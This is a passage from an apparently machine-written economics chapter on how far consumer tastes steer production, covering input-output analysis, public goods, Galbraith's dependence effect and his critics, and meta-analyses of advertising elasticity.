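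Shares of consumer spending cover only what people buy for themselves. Much of what an economy makes goes to other producers, and households use some of it indirectly, such as the steel in their cars. To trace output to the people it ends up serving, economists use input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. It separates the inputs that firms use up in making other goods from final demand, which consists of purchases for consumption, investment, government use or export.

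Take an economy with only two industries, energy and computing. Each unit of computing uses up 0.5 units of energy, and each unit of energy uses up 0.2 units of computing. Households buy 80 units of energy and 10 of computing. Firms buy another 40 units of computing as investment, and there is no government or foreign trade. Each industry has to make enough for its final buyers and for the other industry:

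energy = 80 + 0.5 × computing

computing = 50 + 0.2 × energy

Substituting the second equation into the first gives an energy output of 105 / 0.9, or 116.7 units, and a computing output of 73.3.

For an economy with hundreds of industries, economists write the same equations with matrices. Let x be the list of outputs, f the list of final demands, and A the table of how much of each good goes into a unit of each other good. I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1:

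x = A × x + f

x = (I − A)^-1 × f

The matrix (I − A)^-1, called the Leontief inverse, gives the total output needed for each unit of final demand. When a household in this economy buys one unit of energy, firms must produce 1.11 units of energy and 0.22 units of computing. The extra output is needed because energy firms use computing, computing firms use energy to supply it, and so on. Each full round adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the total converges quickly.

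To find out how much output serves households, put only their purchases into f:

| | Energy | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Households' own purchases | 80 | 10 |
| Output traced to households | 94.4 | 28.9 |
| Output traced to investment | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| Total output | 116.7 | 73.3 |
| Households' share of output | 81% | 39% |

The last row gives each good's human demand share, s_h, the fraction of demand for it that comes from people's own consumption. Households buy only 14 percent of computing output directly, so counting only those sales would greatly underestimate computing's human demand share.

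These shares describe where output goes. They also predict how output would respond to a change in household purchases, but only under the strong assumptions that firms keep using the same inputs per unit and that costs per unit stay the same, which makes k equal to 1. Under those assumptions, if households bought 10 percent less of both goods, energy output would fall by 8.1 percent and computing output by 3.9 percent. If computing became cheaper when households bought less of it, investors would buy more and computing output would fall by less.

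How households affect an industry also matters. Energy firms use about three fifths of the computing traced to households. If households stopped buying computing for themselves, computing output would fall by only 15 percent, and they would have to use less energy to reduce it much further. They also have little say over what kind of computing the energy firms buy. In the terms used for the housing developer, households' influence through energy is fairly strong but not very specific.

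Investment is treated as a final purchase by convention. A firm that buys computers this year may use them to serve households for the next five, and then 39 percent understates how much of the industry ultimately serves people. The firm may instead use them to make equipment for further investment. The accounts for the year of purchase don't distinguish between these uses, which would matter more in an economy where the human share of demand was falling.

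### Needs without money

A need affects production through the market only if someone can pay to meet it. Suppose 20 people in the first town cannot afford any bread. If they become hungrier, the demand curve does not move and bakers bake the same number of loaves. If a charity gives each of them enough money for a loaf a day and they all spend it on rye, demand rises by 20 loaves. The price goes up by 4 cents, bakers bake 15 more loaves, and other customers buy 5 fewer.

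A change in who has money can therefore alter production as much as a change in taste, and a high k is no evidence that an economy meets people's needs. The bakers in this town respond to demand equally well before and after the charity arrives, but the 20 people eat only after it arrives.

A charity can give poor people bread or cash. Whether cash is better depends on whether people spend it well, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Testing Paternalism*, Jesse Cunha (2014) compared parallel government programs that gave food or cash to poor villagers in Mexico. He found no support for giving food on the grounds that people would spend cash on unhealthy things. Since cash also costs less to hand out, this is a good argument for letting villagers choose what to buy.

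Waldfogel's study of gifts supports the same conclusion, since it found that people chose better for themselves than others did for them. An official would presumably do worse than friends and relatives, who usually know a person's tastes far better than an official could. But both studies compare a person's choices with someone else's, so they do not show that people choose as they would on reflection. Gifts and groceries are also not the goods that people most often regret.

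Abba Lerner, who devised the Lerner index, defended buyers on other grounds in *The Economics and Politics of Consumer Sovereignty* (1972). He saw the basic idea of consumer sovereignty as letting everybody have what they prefer whenever this requires no extra sacrifice from anyone else. He recalled telling a teacher that he wanted something and hearing the reply "You do not want that". He wrote that he would have minded less if she had told him that he could not have it or that he was wicked to want it. He was hurt by "the denial of my personality". He felt the same irritation when people dismissed a preference as not genuine because advertising had influenced it.

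Lerner's point is strong against outsiders who claim to know what people really want, but weaker when buyers themselves say they do not want what they are buying.

### People who want to use less

Many social media users say this. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether users mean it, in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

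Some participants, chosen at random, could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This works like a price of $2.50 an hour, since they gave up that amount for each hour they kept using the apps. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39 percent. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the apps are habit-forming, meaning that using one today makes people want it more tomorrow.

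The payment changed the price only temporarily, but it left people wanting less at the old price. This complicates the distinction between a movement along the demand curve and a shift in it, because recent prices of a habit-forming product partly shape people's current tastes for it.

A second randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app but was not paid to do so. The limits took effect the next day, and participants mostly could not override them on the spot. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks, and 78 percent still had limits that constrained them in the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People would be unlikely to pay to restrict themselves unless they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

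Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 percent, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because each extra hour today builds a habit that adds to tomorrow's use. By this estimate, people use these apps about 45 percent more than they would have chosen in advance.

The 31 percent figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds. The participants volunteered through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and reweighting the sample to resemble the American population makes the estimated effect larger. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, and the limit-setting feature alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

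Individuals differ widely from the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report in *Digital addiction* (2026) that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to phone use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones.

People can also overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overusing social media at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users, beyond what they pay. By these estimates, people benefit from social media but use it too much, and a company that responded perfectly to their behavior would supply the excess too.

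### Products people use because others do

Those estimates of value may be misleading. To measure what a platform is worth to someone, economists usually ask how much she would accept to give it up while everyone else stays on it. A student who would be happier if none of her friends had ever joined may still ask for a lot, because leaving by herself would cut her off from them.

Suppose every student at a college would want $30 to quit a platform on her own, but would pay $10 for everyone to quit together. The usual method would value the platform at $30 per student, yet each student is $10 worse off than if the college had never had it. No student can fix this by changing what she uses, because quitting alone would leave her $30 worse off and she can't buy everyone else's departure.

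*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for TikTok and Instagram, based on experiments with college students with real money at stake. Both platforms made students better off by the standard measure, but worse off once the measure included the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which active users of a product would prefer that it did not exist.

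Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) limit the claim somewhat in a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, where they say they found a trap "at least among the college students in this experiment". Students may depend unusually heavily on a platform that their classmates use, so the result might not hold for, say, a retired person who watches cooking videos.

A trap also changes how demand responds. Suppose people use an app 0.5 percent less whenever everyone else uses it 1 percent less. If users' own tastes change so that they would cut their use by 10 percent, each then cuts it further because the others have, and total use falls by:

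10% / (1 − 0.5) = 20%

Users who change their minds together can therefore have twice the influence that their separate decisions would suggest, while a user who does so alone may have almost no effect and lose touch with her friends. An economist who estimated demand by paying a few scattered people to use the app less would miss this extra influence, because their friends would keep using it as before. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment on digital addiction has this limitation.

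### Goods that people can't buy alone

Some needs lead to almost no purchases, even when everyone has money and knows what they want. This is true of public goods, such as street lighting and clean air, which people can use without leaving less for others and which are hard to withhold from those who have not paid.

Suppose a flood wall would cost a town $200,000 and give each of its 1,000 households $300 worth of protection. The wall is worth $300,000 to them in total, so it should be built. But no household would buy a wall for itself, and if the town asks for voluntary contributions, each household does best when the others pay. Too little money comes in, and someone looking only at sales records would conclude that nobody in the town wants flood protection. More accurate elasticity estimates would not correct this, because the households don't express their wish for protection through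 purchases.

The usual solution is for the town to tax each household $200 and build the wall, which leaves every household $100 better off. Residents can then get the wall by voting for it, which they could not do through their own spending. But voting is cruder than spending, because every household gets the same wall and pays the same tax whether it lives by the river or on a hill.

An outside event, such as a flood in the next valley, can make the town's residents want more flood protection. One can still ask how much more the town then builds, but the answer would come from council decisions rather than prices. National accounts record a flood wall as government investment, so it adds nothing to households' own consumption or to the human demand share, even if every resident voted for it.

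## Galbraith's revised sequence: producers who shape demand

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that companies create many of the wants that their products satisfy. He thought Americans in the 1950s had expensive televisions and clean houses but poor schools and filthy streets partly because nobody advertises public goods such as flood walls the way carmakers advertise cars. If he was right, production may follow consumer demand that producers themselves have shaped.

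### The dependence effect

Galbraith attacked a common argument for producing more, that people want more goods and are better off when they get them. He thought this argument works only if the wants arise independently of production. In the chapter *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) imagines a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. It would make sense to find him these things. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase made them try harder, he might wonder whether to keep getting goods or to get rid of some of the demons.

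The dependence effect is Galbraith's name for how "wants are increasingly created by the process by which they are satisfied" as a society gets richer. Some of this happens through emulation, as when one family buys a new car and the neighbors then want one too. Producers also create wants deliberately, through advertising and salesmanship. American advertising spending reached about $110 billion in 1987, though Galbraith did not count all of it as want creation.

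Galbraith took the success of advertising as evidence that the wants it creates are not urgent. A hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him about food, so the people whom advertisers can persuade must have already met their most pressing needs. He concluded that one can no longer assume that more production makes people better off, because it may also give them more wants to satisfy. He compared economists who call for more production to a charitable man who keeps collecting money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to fill them.

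Economists had long known that production affects wants. *The management of specific demand* (Dunn, 2010) quotes Alfred Marshall, a leading British economist of around 1900, who thought that as people develop, new activities lead to new wants more than the other way round. In 1924 the American economist Frank Knight compared wants to the channel of a river, which determines where the water runs at any moment but is shaped by the water over a long period. Treating tastes as fixed may therefore give accurate predictions of next month's bread sales but very inaccurate ones for the next fifty years.

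### Why a large company would manage demand

Galbraith (1967), in *The New Industrial State*, explained why large companies need to influence what people want, using Ford as his main example. Henry Ford and his partners formed the company in June 1903 and put their first car on the market that October. They had about 125 workers and had raised $28,000 in cash by selling stock. The machine shop that made their engines could have switched to steam power within hours. When early customers complained that the brakes did not work, the company could fix them quickly.

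Ford took three and a half years to prepare the Mustang, which went on sale in the spring of 1964. The company spent $9 million on engineering and styling and $50 million on tooling that was useful only for this car. It settled the design about 18 months before the launch, and any substantial change after that would have meant redoing much of the work. If it had misjudged demand, Ford could have lost most of the $59 million.

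Galbraith thought that advanced technology forced companies to commit money years in advance. To make a complicated product such as a car, a company has to divide the work among specialists, such as metallurgists and engineers, who must start long before the first car leaves the factory. The company therefore decides what to spend based on forecasts of costs, prices and sales. Galbraith called the specialists and managers who make these decisions the technostructure. In his view, they care most about their own security and the company's growth, and want profit mainly to satisfy shareholders and pay for expansion.

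A revenue forecast depends on both price and quantity, so the technostructure tries to control both. Large companies with few rivals can usually hold their prices steady. But Galbraith noticed that steady prices make sales less predictable, because companies no longer cut prices to win back customers when demand falls.

The formula for k supports Galbraith. Suppose people would buy 10 percent fewer cars at the current price. If the carmaker keeps its price and makes only as many cars as people will buy, output falls by 10 percent, so k is 1. A company that keeps its prices fixed is therefore fully exposed to changes in taste unless it can influence them.

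Companies try to shape demand by advertising and by designing products, packaging and annual models around features that help sell them. When sales slip, a company looks for a new sales strategy and, Galbraith thought, usually finds one. Its rivals then do the same. The result is a rough balance in which each keeps a fairly reliable share of the market. Companies that cannot afford to keep up, such as the carmakers Packard and Studebaker, disappear. If total car sales slip, every carmaker responds, and Galbraith expected their combined efforts to offset the fall.

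The revised sequence requires customers whom sellers can persuade. Galbraith (2007), in a later edition of *The New Industrial State*, observes that a sober, hungry man will spend his last dollar only on food, but a salesman may talk a well-fed person into buying an electric toothbrush instead of an electric razor. Persuasion works on buyers as a group rather than on every individual, so a determined person can ignore it without upsetting the company's plans.

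Economists usually teach that instructions run from consumers, through the market, to producers. Galbraith called this the accepted sequence. In his revised sequence, the producer decides what to make and then persuades people to buy it. He wrote that the two sequences existed side by side, "in the manner of a reversible chemical reaction". Farmers and small businesses still followed the accepted sequence, and customers of large companies could still refuse to buy.

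Galbraith thought producers' influence over demand also undermined a common argument against regulation. Opponents of rules on dangerous cars or drugs often said these interfered with the consumer's free choice. He replied that if sellers already manage that choice, the rules mostly restrict the sellers' right to manage it.

### Are learned wants less important?

The debate over Galbraith's books conflated three claims: that sellers influence what people want, that they determine what people want, and that wants which sellers helped to form deserve less weight. The third claim is about welfare, and elasticities can't be used to test it. The first two differ in degree, so one can at least try to measure how much control sellers have.

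Friedrich Hayek, an economist of the Austrian school, accepted that production influences wants. In a 1961 article reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), he wrote that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else from others. But he thought it "a complete non sequitur" to conclude that learned wants are unimportant. His own taste for Jane Austen's novels did not originate with him, and nobody could have wanted them before she wrote them. Hayek argued that Galbraith's reasoning would leave these novels, music and painting with little value. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, and few people think this makes the taste worthless.

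Galbraith had partly anticipated this objection. He accepted that a want can have a bizarre or even immoral origin and still be worth satisfying. He objected only when the process of satisfying a want also creates it. But producing Austen's novels also created the want for them, so Hayek seems right that the origin of a want does not determine its importance.

A weaker version of Galbraith's argument still holds. If a company makes people want a new detergent and then sells it to them, the sale is a gain only if they end up better off than they were before they wanted it. Most readers of Austen would say they are better off for having come to want her novels. People who buy a detergent whose only novelty is the package may not be better off, and their purchase doesn't show whether they are.

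### Can sellers determine what people want?

Hayek also denied that any producer can determine what consumers want. A producer's success depends on what its rivals do and on many other influences, including the example of other consumers. He complained that Galbraith avoided the word "determine" but implied it by calling wants the fruit of production. He admitted that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers had this power.

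Sellers can cancel a change in taste without any one of them being in control. If people lose interest in bread, every bakery may advertise more to protect its own sales, and together they may restore the demand for bread. Galbraith thought the car industry worked this way. Hayek's argument is convincing about one bakery, but the lack of a single controlling producer does not refute Galbraith.

Rothbard, in the Mises Institute's *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*, asked why companies spend so much on market research if they can create any want they like. People already want a cleanser that needs no rubbing, so it would be cheaper to make and advertise one than to convince them they need a blue cleanser. He also argued that if production could create its own demand, no business would have to worry about losses.

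Galbraith opened his chapter on managing demand with a passage from *Fortune* magazine about Bristol-Myers. According to the passage, the company usually began with consumer tests and ideas for advertising, and only then asked its laboratories for a product to match. This could support either the accepted sequence or Galbraith's revised one, because such tests might reveal what people want or what a salesman could talk them into wanting.

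Rothbard's argument suggests that sellers will go along with a change in taste when this costs less than resisting it. A bakery that earns the same on white and rye bread loses little when customers switch between them, but it loses a lot when they give up bread. It would therefore resist a fall in the demand for bread more than a shift from one kind to another. The mix of goods might follow people's tastes fairly closely even if sellers could keep total sales steady.

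Critics often cited the Edsel, a Ford car launched in the late 1950s that few people bought. Galbraith replied that the Edsel was famous because such failures were rare. The British economist James Meade, who agreed with much of Galbraith's book, thought there were many other, less dramatic failures. An extract from his review appears in *Friedman on Galbraith and on Curing the British Disease* (1977), which prints a lecture by the economist Milton Friedman alongside other critics' views. Counting failures can't settle the matter, since nobody knows how many products would have failed without persuasion. The Edsel is also evidence about whether sellers can make people want a new product, not whether they can cancel a change in taste for an old one.

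Another critic, Frank McFadzean of Shell, gave the example of British coal. After the Second World War, people had talked of producing 220 million tons a year, but cheaper and more convenient fuels became available. McFadzean predicted that nothing the state-owned coal board did to win over customers would prevent a large fall in output. His example shows that a giant producer can lose its market, but it is weak evidence about how well sellers can resist a change in taste, because customers were leaving partly because other fuels cost less.

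### Rival advertisers

Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, wrote the best-known attack on *The New Industrial State* in 1967. As Galbraith later summarized it, Solow thought that rival advertising campaigns, such as those of the car rental companies Hertz and Avis, largely cancel out and leave consumers' basic choices unchanged. Galbraith replied that by this logic cigarette and whiskey advertisements would not make anyone smoke or drink more. He argued that if advertising can move customers between companies that sell the same product, it must also be able to move them between products.

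Neither conclusion follows. Suppose Hertz and Avis are the same size and each persuades 5 percent of the other's customers to switch. Their market shares stay the same, as Solow expected. The total number of rentals may also stay the same, or it may rise because the commercials make travelers think of renting a car instead of taking a taxi. Market shares can't show which has happened, so one has to look at total rentals to find out whether sellers weaken consumers' influence on the number of rental cars.

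In an extract printed with Friedman's lecture, Solow wrote that the issue was whether salesmanship had freed large corporations from having to "meet a market test". He too thought Galbraith had offered no evidence that it had, and suggested that this was perhaps why Galbraith stated his conclusion "so confidently and so often". Solow added that giant corporations operate mainly in manufacturing and public utilities, and matter much less in trade and services.

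Galbraith answered that economists who concentrate on small questions can miss large errors in their assumptions. He cited a 1967 study by William Comanor and Thomas Wilson, which found higher profits in industries that advertise heavily. But he did not rest his case on it, because companies have goals other than profit and researchers disagreed about the finding. His caution was reasonable, but it left him without a test of his own. Even a sympathetic reviewer, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1967, regretted that Galbraith lacked solid evidence that the technostructure had become the center of power.

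### Friedman and Demsetz look for evidence

In his 1976 lecture, Friedman said he knew of no serious scholar who had confirmed Galbraith's picture of the economy. He thought much advertising merely informs people, and that a smart company finds out what the public wants instead of trying to change it. Galbraith accepted that some advertising, such as classified ads, only informs, but he doubted that anyone needed to learn that the American Tobacco Company sold cigarettes.

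Friedman also suggested that Galbraith was more of a missionary than a scientist. If advertisers create ordinary people's tastes, those tastes deserve no special respect, and intellectuals may feel entitled to replace them with better ones. This might explain why the theory appealed to Galbraith, but it is not evidence that the theory is false.

Friedman's better argument relied on Harold Demsetz, who tried to turn Galbraith's ideas into predictions. Demsetz looked for industries where the technostructure should be strong, using signs such as heavy investment, extensive advertising, few competitors, large firms and military production. If Galbraith was right, companies in these industries should sacrifice profit for sales growth and have steadier incomes than other companies. Demsetz studied 375 industries and found no confirmation of either prediction.

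He also examined 13 large defense contractors, because Galbraith thought companies that sold to the government had unusual control over their own future. From 1949 to 1964, their shareholders' yearly returns fluctuated about 21 percent more than the returns on randomly chosen groups of 13 stocks.

These results count against the idea that large companies control their markets. Galbraith argued that companies managed demand to make sales predictable, so companies that were good at it should have had steadier incomes. But the tests are little help in estimating how much of a change in taste sellers can offset, because profits also depend on wages, materials and the state of the economy, and stock prices move when investors change their expectations. A company could offset half of every change in taste and still have an unsteady income.

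### Preferences that nobody set out to create

Herbert Gintis, a radical economist, criticized Galbraith on different grounds in the early 1970s. He agreed that the economy shapes people's preferences but thought Galbraith had overstated the influence of advertising. He argued that people form their preferences through the institutions in which they live, especially through their work. If their jobs are dull and their neighborhoods offer little company, they look for satisfaction in things they can buy, which is a sensible response to the choices they have. Getting rid of advertisements would therefore not make them want much less.

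Galbraith came close to this view when he wrote that advertising as a whole helps to form people who work reliably because they always need more. He also gave emulation a role, but he still treated persuasion by sellers as the main way a large company deals with its customers, whereas Gintis could explain people's interest in goods without such persuasion.

If Gintis was right, production can closely follow preferences that the economy itself has shaped. Suppose long working hours make people prefer ready-made meals to cooking. Food companies may respond fully to this preference, and to any later change in it, without trying to influence anyone. An economist would correctly find that production responds to taste, but this finding would not show where the taste came from or whether people would have developed it if working hours had been shorter.

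### What Galbraith conceded

In his introduction to the 1985 fourth edition of *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith qualified his view of how well large companies can plan. He admitted that he had not foreseen how far Japanese competition would disrupt planning in older American industries, or how mediocre large organizations can become.

His son, the economist James Galbraith, defended him in The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic We Live In*. He argued that the success of Japanese companies did not prove that markets rule, because it was one planning system moving into another's territory. This may describe the companies fairly, but many American buyers still left American carmakers despite the carmakers' salesmanship.

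The elder Galbraith still held to his main claim in his introduction to the 1998 edition of *The Affluent Society*, where he described the order of events as "First you make the good, then you make the market." He thought people now accepted that the consumer is "less than sovereign", and noted that the Edsel seemed to have disappeared from the textbooks.

But saying that consumers are "less than sovereign" is a much weaker claim than saying that sellers determine what they want. A 1972 review in The New York Review of Books had already remarked that economists could admit that advertising helps to guide shoppers but could not accept Galbraith's whole system. If both sides agree that sellers have some influence and that customers can still refuse to buy, they disagree only about how much sellers reduce consumers' influence.

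### Measuring how much sellers cancel

Suppose people's tastes change for a reason that has nothing to do with sellers, and at the current price they would now buy T percent more or less of a good. Sellers may respond by persuading people or by controlling what they see, for example by moving a product to the front of the shop. The seller offset, w, is the fraction of the original change that sellers cancel in this way. The shift in demand that remains is:

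D = T − w × T = (1 − w) × T

Output changes by k times the shift in demand:

q = k × D = (1 − w) × k × T

The share of an independent change in taste that reaches production is therefore (1 − w) × k.

In the pork example, k was 0.52. Suppose that, because of a medical finding, people would buy 10 percent less pork at today's price. The table shows what happens at three values of w.

| Seller offset (w) | Shift in demand after sellers respond | Change in price | Change in output |
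|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10% | −2.4% | −5.2% |
| 0.5 | −5% | −1.2% | −2.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When w is 1, farmers produce as much pork as before, and shoppers willingly buy all of it. Yet the medical finding has had no effect on production, and any other change in taste that sellers cancel as completely would have no effect either. So people's preferences do not direct how much pork farmers produce.

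This is harder to detect than the official who always orders 1,000 white loaves, because he had to cut the price when his town came to prefer rye. When w is 1, neither the price nor the quantity changes, so the sales records look the same as if tastes had never changed. The change might still show up in what sellers spend on persuasion.

When a company holds its price steady and makes whatever people will buy, k is 1, so its response depends only on w. If such a carmaker cancels 90 percent of a 10 percent fall in taste for its cars, it makes only 1 percent fewer. An economist who looked only at k would think the carmaker followed its customers perfectly.

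Sellers can also amplify a change in taste, which makes w negative. If rye bread becomes popular after the finding about fiber, bakeries may start to advertise it. If their advertising adds a fifth to the original change, w is −0.2. With k at 0.52, a 10 percent rise in taste for rye would then increase output by 6.2 percent instead of 5.2. Rothbard's argument makes this likely wherever sellers find it cheaper to follow a new taste than to fight it, so w may well differ between goods gaining favor and goods losing it.

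The seller offset measures how sellers respond to changes in taste that begin elsewhere. It leaves out changes that sellers begin themselves, which also worried Galbraith. For example, pork producers could spend heavily to make people want more pork and still do nothing in response to a health scare. Then w would be 0 for the scare, even though the producers had helped to create the demand.

A valid test of consumers' influence must therefore start with a change in taste that sellers did not cause. If a campaign by pork producers makes people want 10 percent more pork, output rises by 5.2 percent, the same as if the change had begun with consumers. Even a change in taste that follows a medical finding is a fair test only if producers did not pay for the research.

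The test also needs a measure of how much tastes changed before sellers responded. Lusk's estimate of how newspaper stories shifted demand for eggs around San Francisco includes the effect of any advertising egg producers ran in response, so it measures D rather than T. If producers had canceled half of the change, the stories would originally have shifted tastes by twice as much as he found, and only half of k would have reached production. To measure T, he would have needed another city where people read the same stories but egg producers did not respond.

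## How strongly sellers move demand: advertising, platforms and AI agents

Economists can seldom estimate the seller offset (w) directly, because they rarely find two similar cities where sellers respond to a change in taste in only one. But they have often measured how much more people buy when a company advertises more. The size of this effect limits how much of a change in taste sellers could cancel by advertising.

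The advertising elasticity, e_a, is the percentage rise in sales when advertising rises 1 percent and the price stays the same. If e_a is 0.1, a bakery that advertises 10 percent more sells about 1 percent more bread. Short-term elasticities cover only sales in the same period as the advertising, while long-term elasticities also include later sales, such as those to people who tried the bread because of an ad and came back for more.

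### Why the estimates fell

Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011), in *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity*, averaged 872 short-term estimates of advertising elasticity for individual brands from 57 studies published between 1960 and 2008. The average was 0.12, and 53 percent of the estimates were significantly above zero. A similar review in 1984 found an average of 0.22.

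Many such estimates come from records of advertising and sales, which are as easy to misread as records of prices and sales. A toy company advertises most before Christmas, when people would buy toys anyway. Many companies also set their advertising budgets as a percentage of sales. In both cases, advertising and sales rise and fall together even if the ads persuade nobody.

Comparing ad spending with sales can be a misleading way to judge whether ads work. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis described experiments at the online marketplace eBay in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). eBay had been paying search engines to show its ads to people who searched for its name. When it stopped paying two of them, 99.5 percent of the lost clicks still reached the site through ordinary search results. It then turned off its other Google search ads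 in about 30 percent of the United States for 60 days, and sales there hardly fell. Blake and his colleagues estimated that eBay lost 63 cents on every dollar it spent on these ads, although the simple comparison had made them look hugely profitable.

eBay's ads attracted some new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks from people who already shopped there often. A little-known company might get much more from similar ads.

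*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 well-known brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks, using sales from 12,671 American stores between 2010 and 2014. Companies buy as much as 80 percent of their television time well in advance. Later, they often cannot get the slot they want in a particular city and week, or they get an unwanted slot as part of a bundle. The amount of advertising a city sees in a given week is therefore partly accidental, and the study used this variation to estimate how advertising affects sales.

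Shapiro and colleagues found a median long-term advertising elasticity of 0.030 when they made no allowance for where and when companies advertise. The median fell to 0.022 when they allowed for lasting differences between stores, and to 0.015 when they also allowed for the seasons. Their preferred estimates have a median of 0.014 and a mean of 0.023. They could not distinguish the elasticity from zero for two thirds of the brands.

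They also compared stores on either side of the boundary between two television markets, where shoppers are similar but see different amounts of advertising. The median was again 0.014. Poor data do not seem to explain the low figures, because the average was even lower, about 0.01, among the brands with the most informative data.

Selective publication also inflated the older averages. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.02 and a small study has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of 0.05. Its estimate will be statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.10, five times the true value. If journals mostly publish significant results, the small studies they publish will greatly exaggerate the effect.

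In *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) examined 538 estimates from 40 studies and found that the less precise ones tended to be larger. They used this trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, which lowered the short-term average from 0.09 to 0.0008 and the long-term average from 0.14 to 0.03. Neither adjusted average differs significantly from zero.

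The short-term elasticity of 0.0008 depends heavily on the method used to combine the studies, which gives most of the weight to the most precise ones. A standard method that weights the studies more equally and does not correct for publication bias gives 0.02. The long-term elasticity is based on only 42 estimates. Korkames and colleagues expect elasticities to range from about 0.003 to 0.10 depending on the circumstances, with internet advertising having the largest effect.

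For established brands, a typical advertising elasticity is probably a few hundredths. In randomized experiments from the 1980s, researchers showed different television ads to different households. The average elasticity for established products was 0.05, which is closer to the recent estimates than to the old reviews.

### What it would take to cancel a fall in taste

Suppose people come to want 10 percent less of a brand at its current price. With a constant advertising elasticity, multiplying advertising by m multiplies sales by m to the power e_a. To get sales back to where they were, the company needs:

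0.9 × m^(e_a) = 1

m = (1 / 0.9)^(1 / e_a)

If e_a is 0.1, m is about 2.9, so the company has to advertise almost three times as much. If e_a is 0.01, it has to advertise about 38,000 times as much. The table also shows how much more advertising would cancel half of the change.

| Advertising elasticity (e_a) | Where the figure comes from | Advertising needed to cancel half the fall (w = 0.5) | Advertising needed to cancel all of it (w = 1) |
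|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1984 review | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.12 | Sethuraman and colleagues | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.10 | Top of the range in Korkames and colleagues | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.05 | Experiments in the 1980s | 2.9 times | 8.2 times |
| 0.023 | Shapiro and colleagues | 10 times | 98 times |
| 0.01 | Illustration | 223 times | 38,000 times |

Multiples as large as 98 and 38,000 mean that such a company cannot cancel the change by advertising more. They are not forecasts, because nobody has observed a company advertising even 98 times as much as usual, and people would presumably stop noticing the ads long before advertising reached that level.

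Even where the multiple is modest, advertising may cost more than the sales it saves are worth. The median brand that Shapiro and colleagues studied spent 2.8 percent of its sales revenue on television ads. Suppose it earns 30 cents, before advertising, on each extra dollar of sales. With an elasticity of 0.1, offsetting a fall in taste that would cut sales by 10 percent means spending an extra 1.87 × 2.8, or about 5.2 percent of revenue. The sales saved would earn only 10 × 0.3, or 3 percent of revenue, so the company would do better to accept the lost sales.

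With an elasticity of 0.22, the extra advertising would cost only 1.7 percent of revenue and be well worth it. Galbraith's strong claim, that large companies can offset most changes in what people want, was therefore more plausible given the estimates economists had in the 1980s than it is now.

Galbraith might have answered that companies want growth and security more than profit, and some evidence supports this. Shapiro and colleagues found that advertising in a typical week lost money for more than 80 percent of brands, so companies do advertise more than is profitable, although overspending does not make the ads more effective. The researchers suggest that managers may fear for their careers if they admit that the ads don't pay, or may believe the old, inflated estimates.

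These results apply to television ads for familiar groceries and household goods. Sethuraman and colleagues found higher elasticities for durable goods and for products early in their life, and Galbraith's main example was a new car. An advertising elasticity also leaves out the other methods he described, such as annual models. The results are therefore strong evidence against a w near 1 for a long-established detergent whose maker can use only television ads, but much weaker evidence against it for a carmaker.

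### From one brand to a whole category

A brand's advertising elasticity does not show how advertising affects total sales of that kind of product, because some of the extra customers may come from rivals, as with Hertz and Avis. Suppose two bakeries of equal size each advertise 10 percent more, and each one's ads raise its own sales by 0.5 percent. If each bakery's ads also reduce the other's sales by 0.2 percent, total sales rise by only 0.3 percent. If the ads instead remind people of bread, each bakery also gains from the other's ads, and total sales rise by more than 0.5 percent.

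When people across a town want less bread, the bakeries' combined ability to resist the decline depends on this total effect. Solow and Galbraith disagreed about it in 1967, and Grabowski (1976) tried to settle the question with data in *The Effects of Advertising on the Interindustry Distribution of Demand*.

The strongest evidence for Galbraith at the time came from William Comanor and Thomas Wilson, who in 1974 estimated demand for about thirty categories of manufactured goods and concluded that advertising generally had a far greater effect than prices did. Grabowski noticed a problem with their data, which came from corporate tax returns. The tax authorities assigned all of a company's sales and advertising to its main line of business. If a food company bought a large soap maker and soap became its main business, all its sales and advertising would move from food to soap in the data.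 Sales and advertising would then rise together in soap and fall together in food, even if consumers were buying the same things as before.

Another economist, Lester Taylor, had instead used sales figures from the national accounts for the same years and found that advertising mattered in only a few categories.

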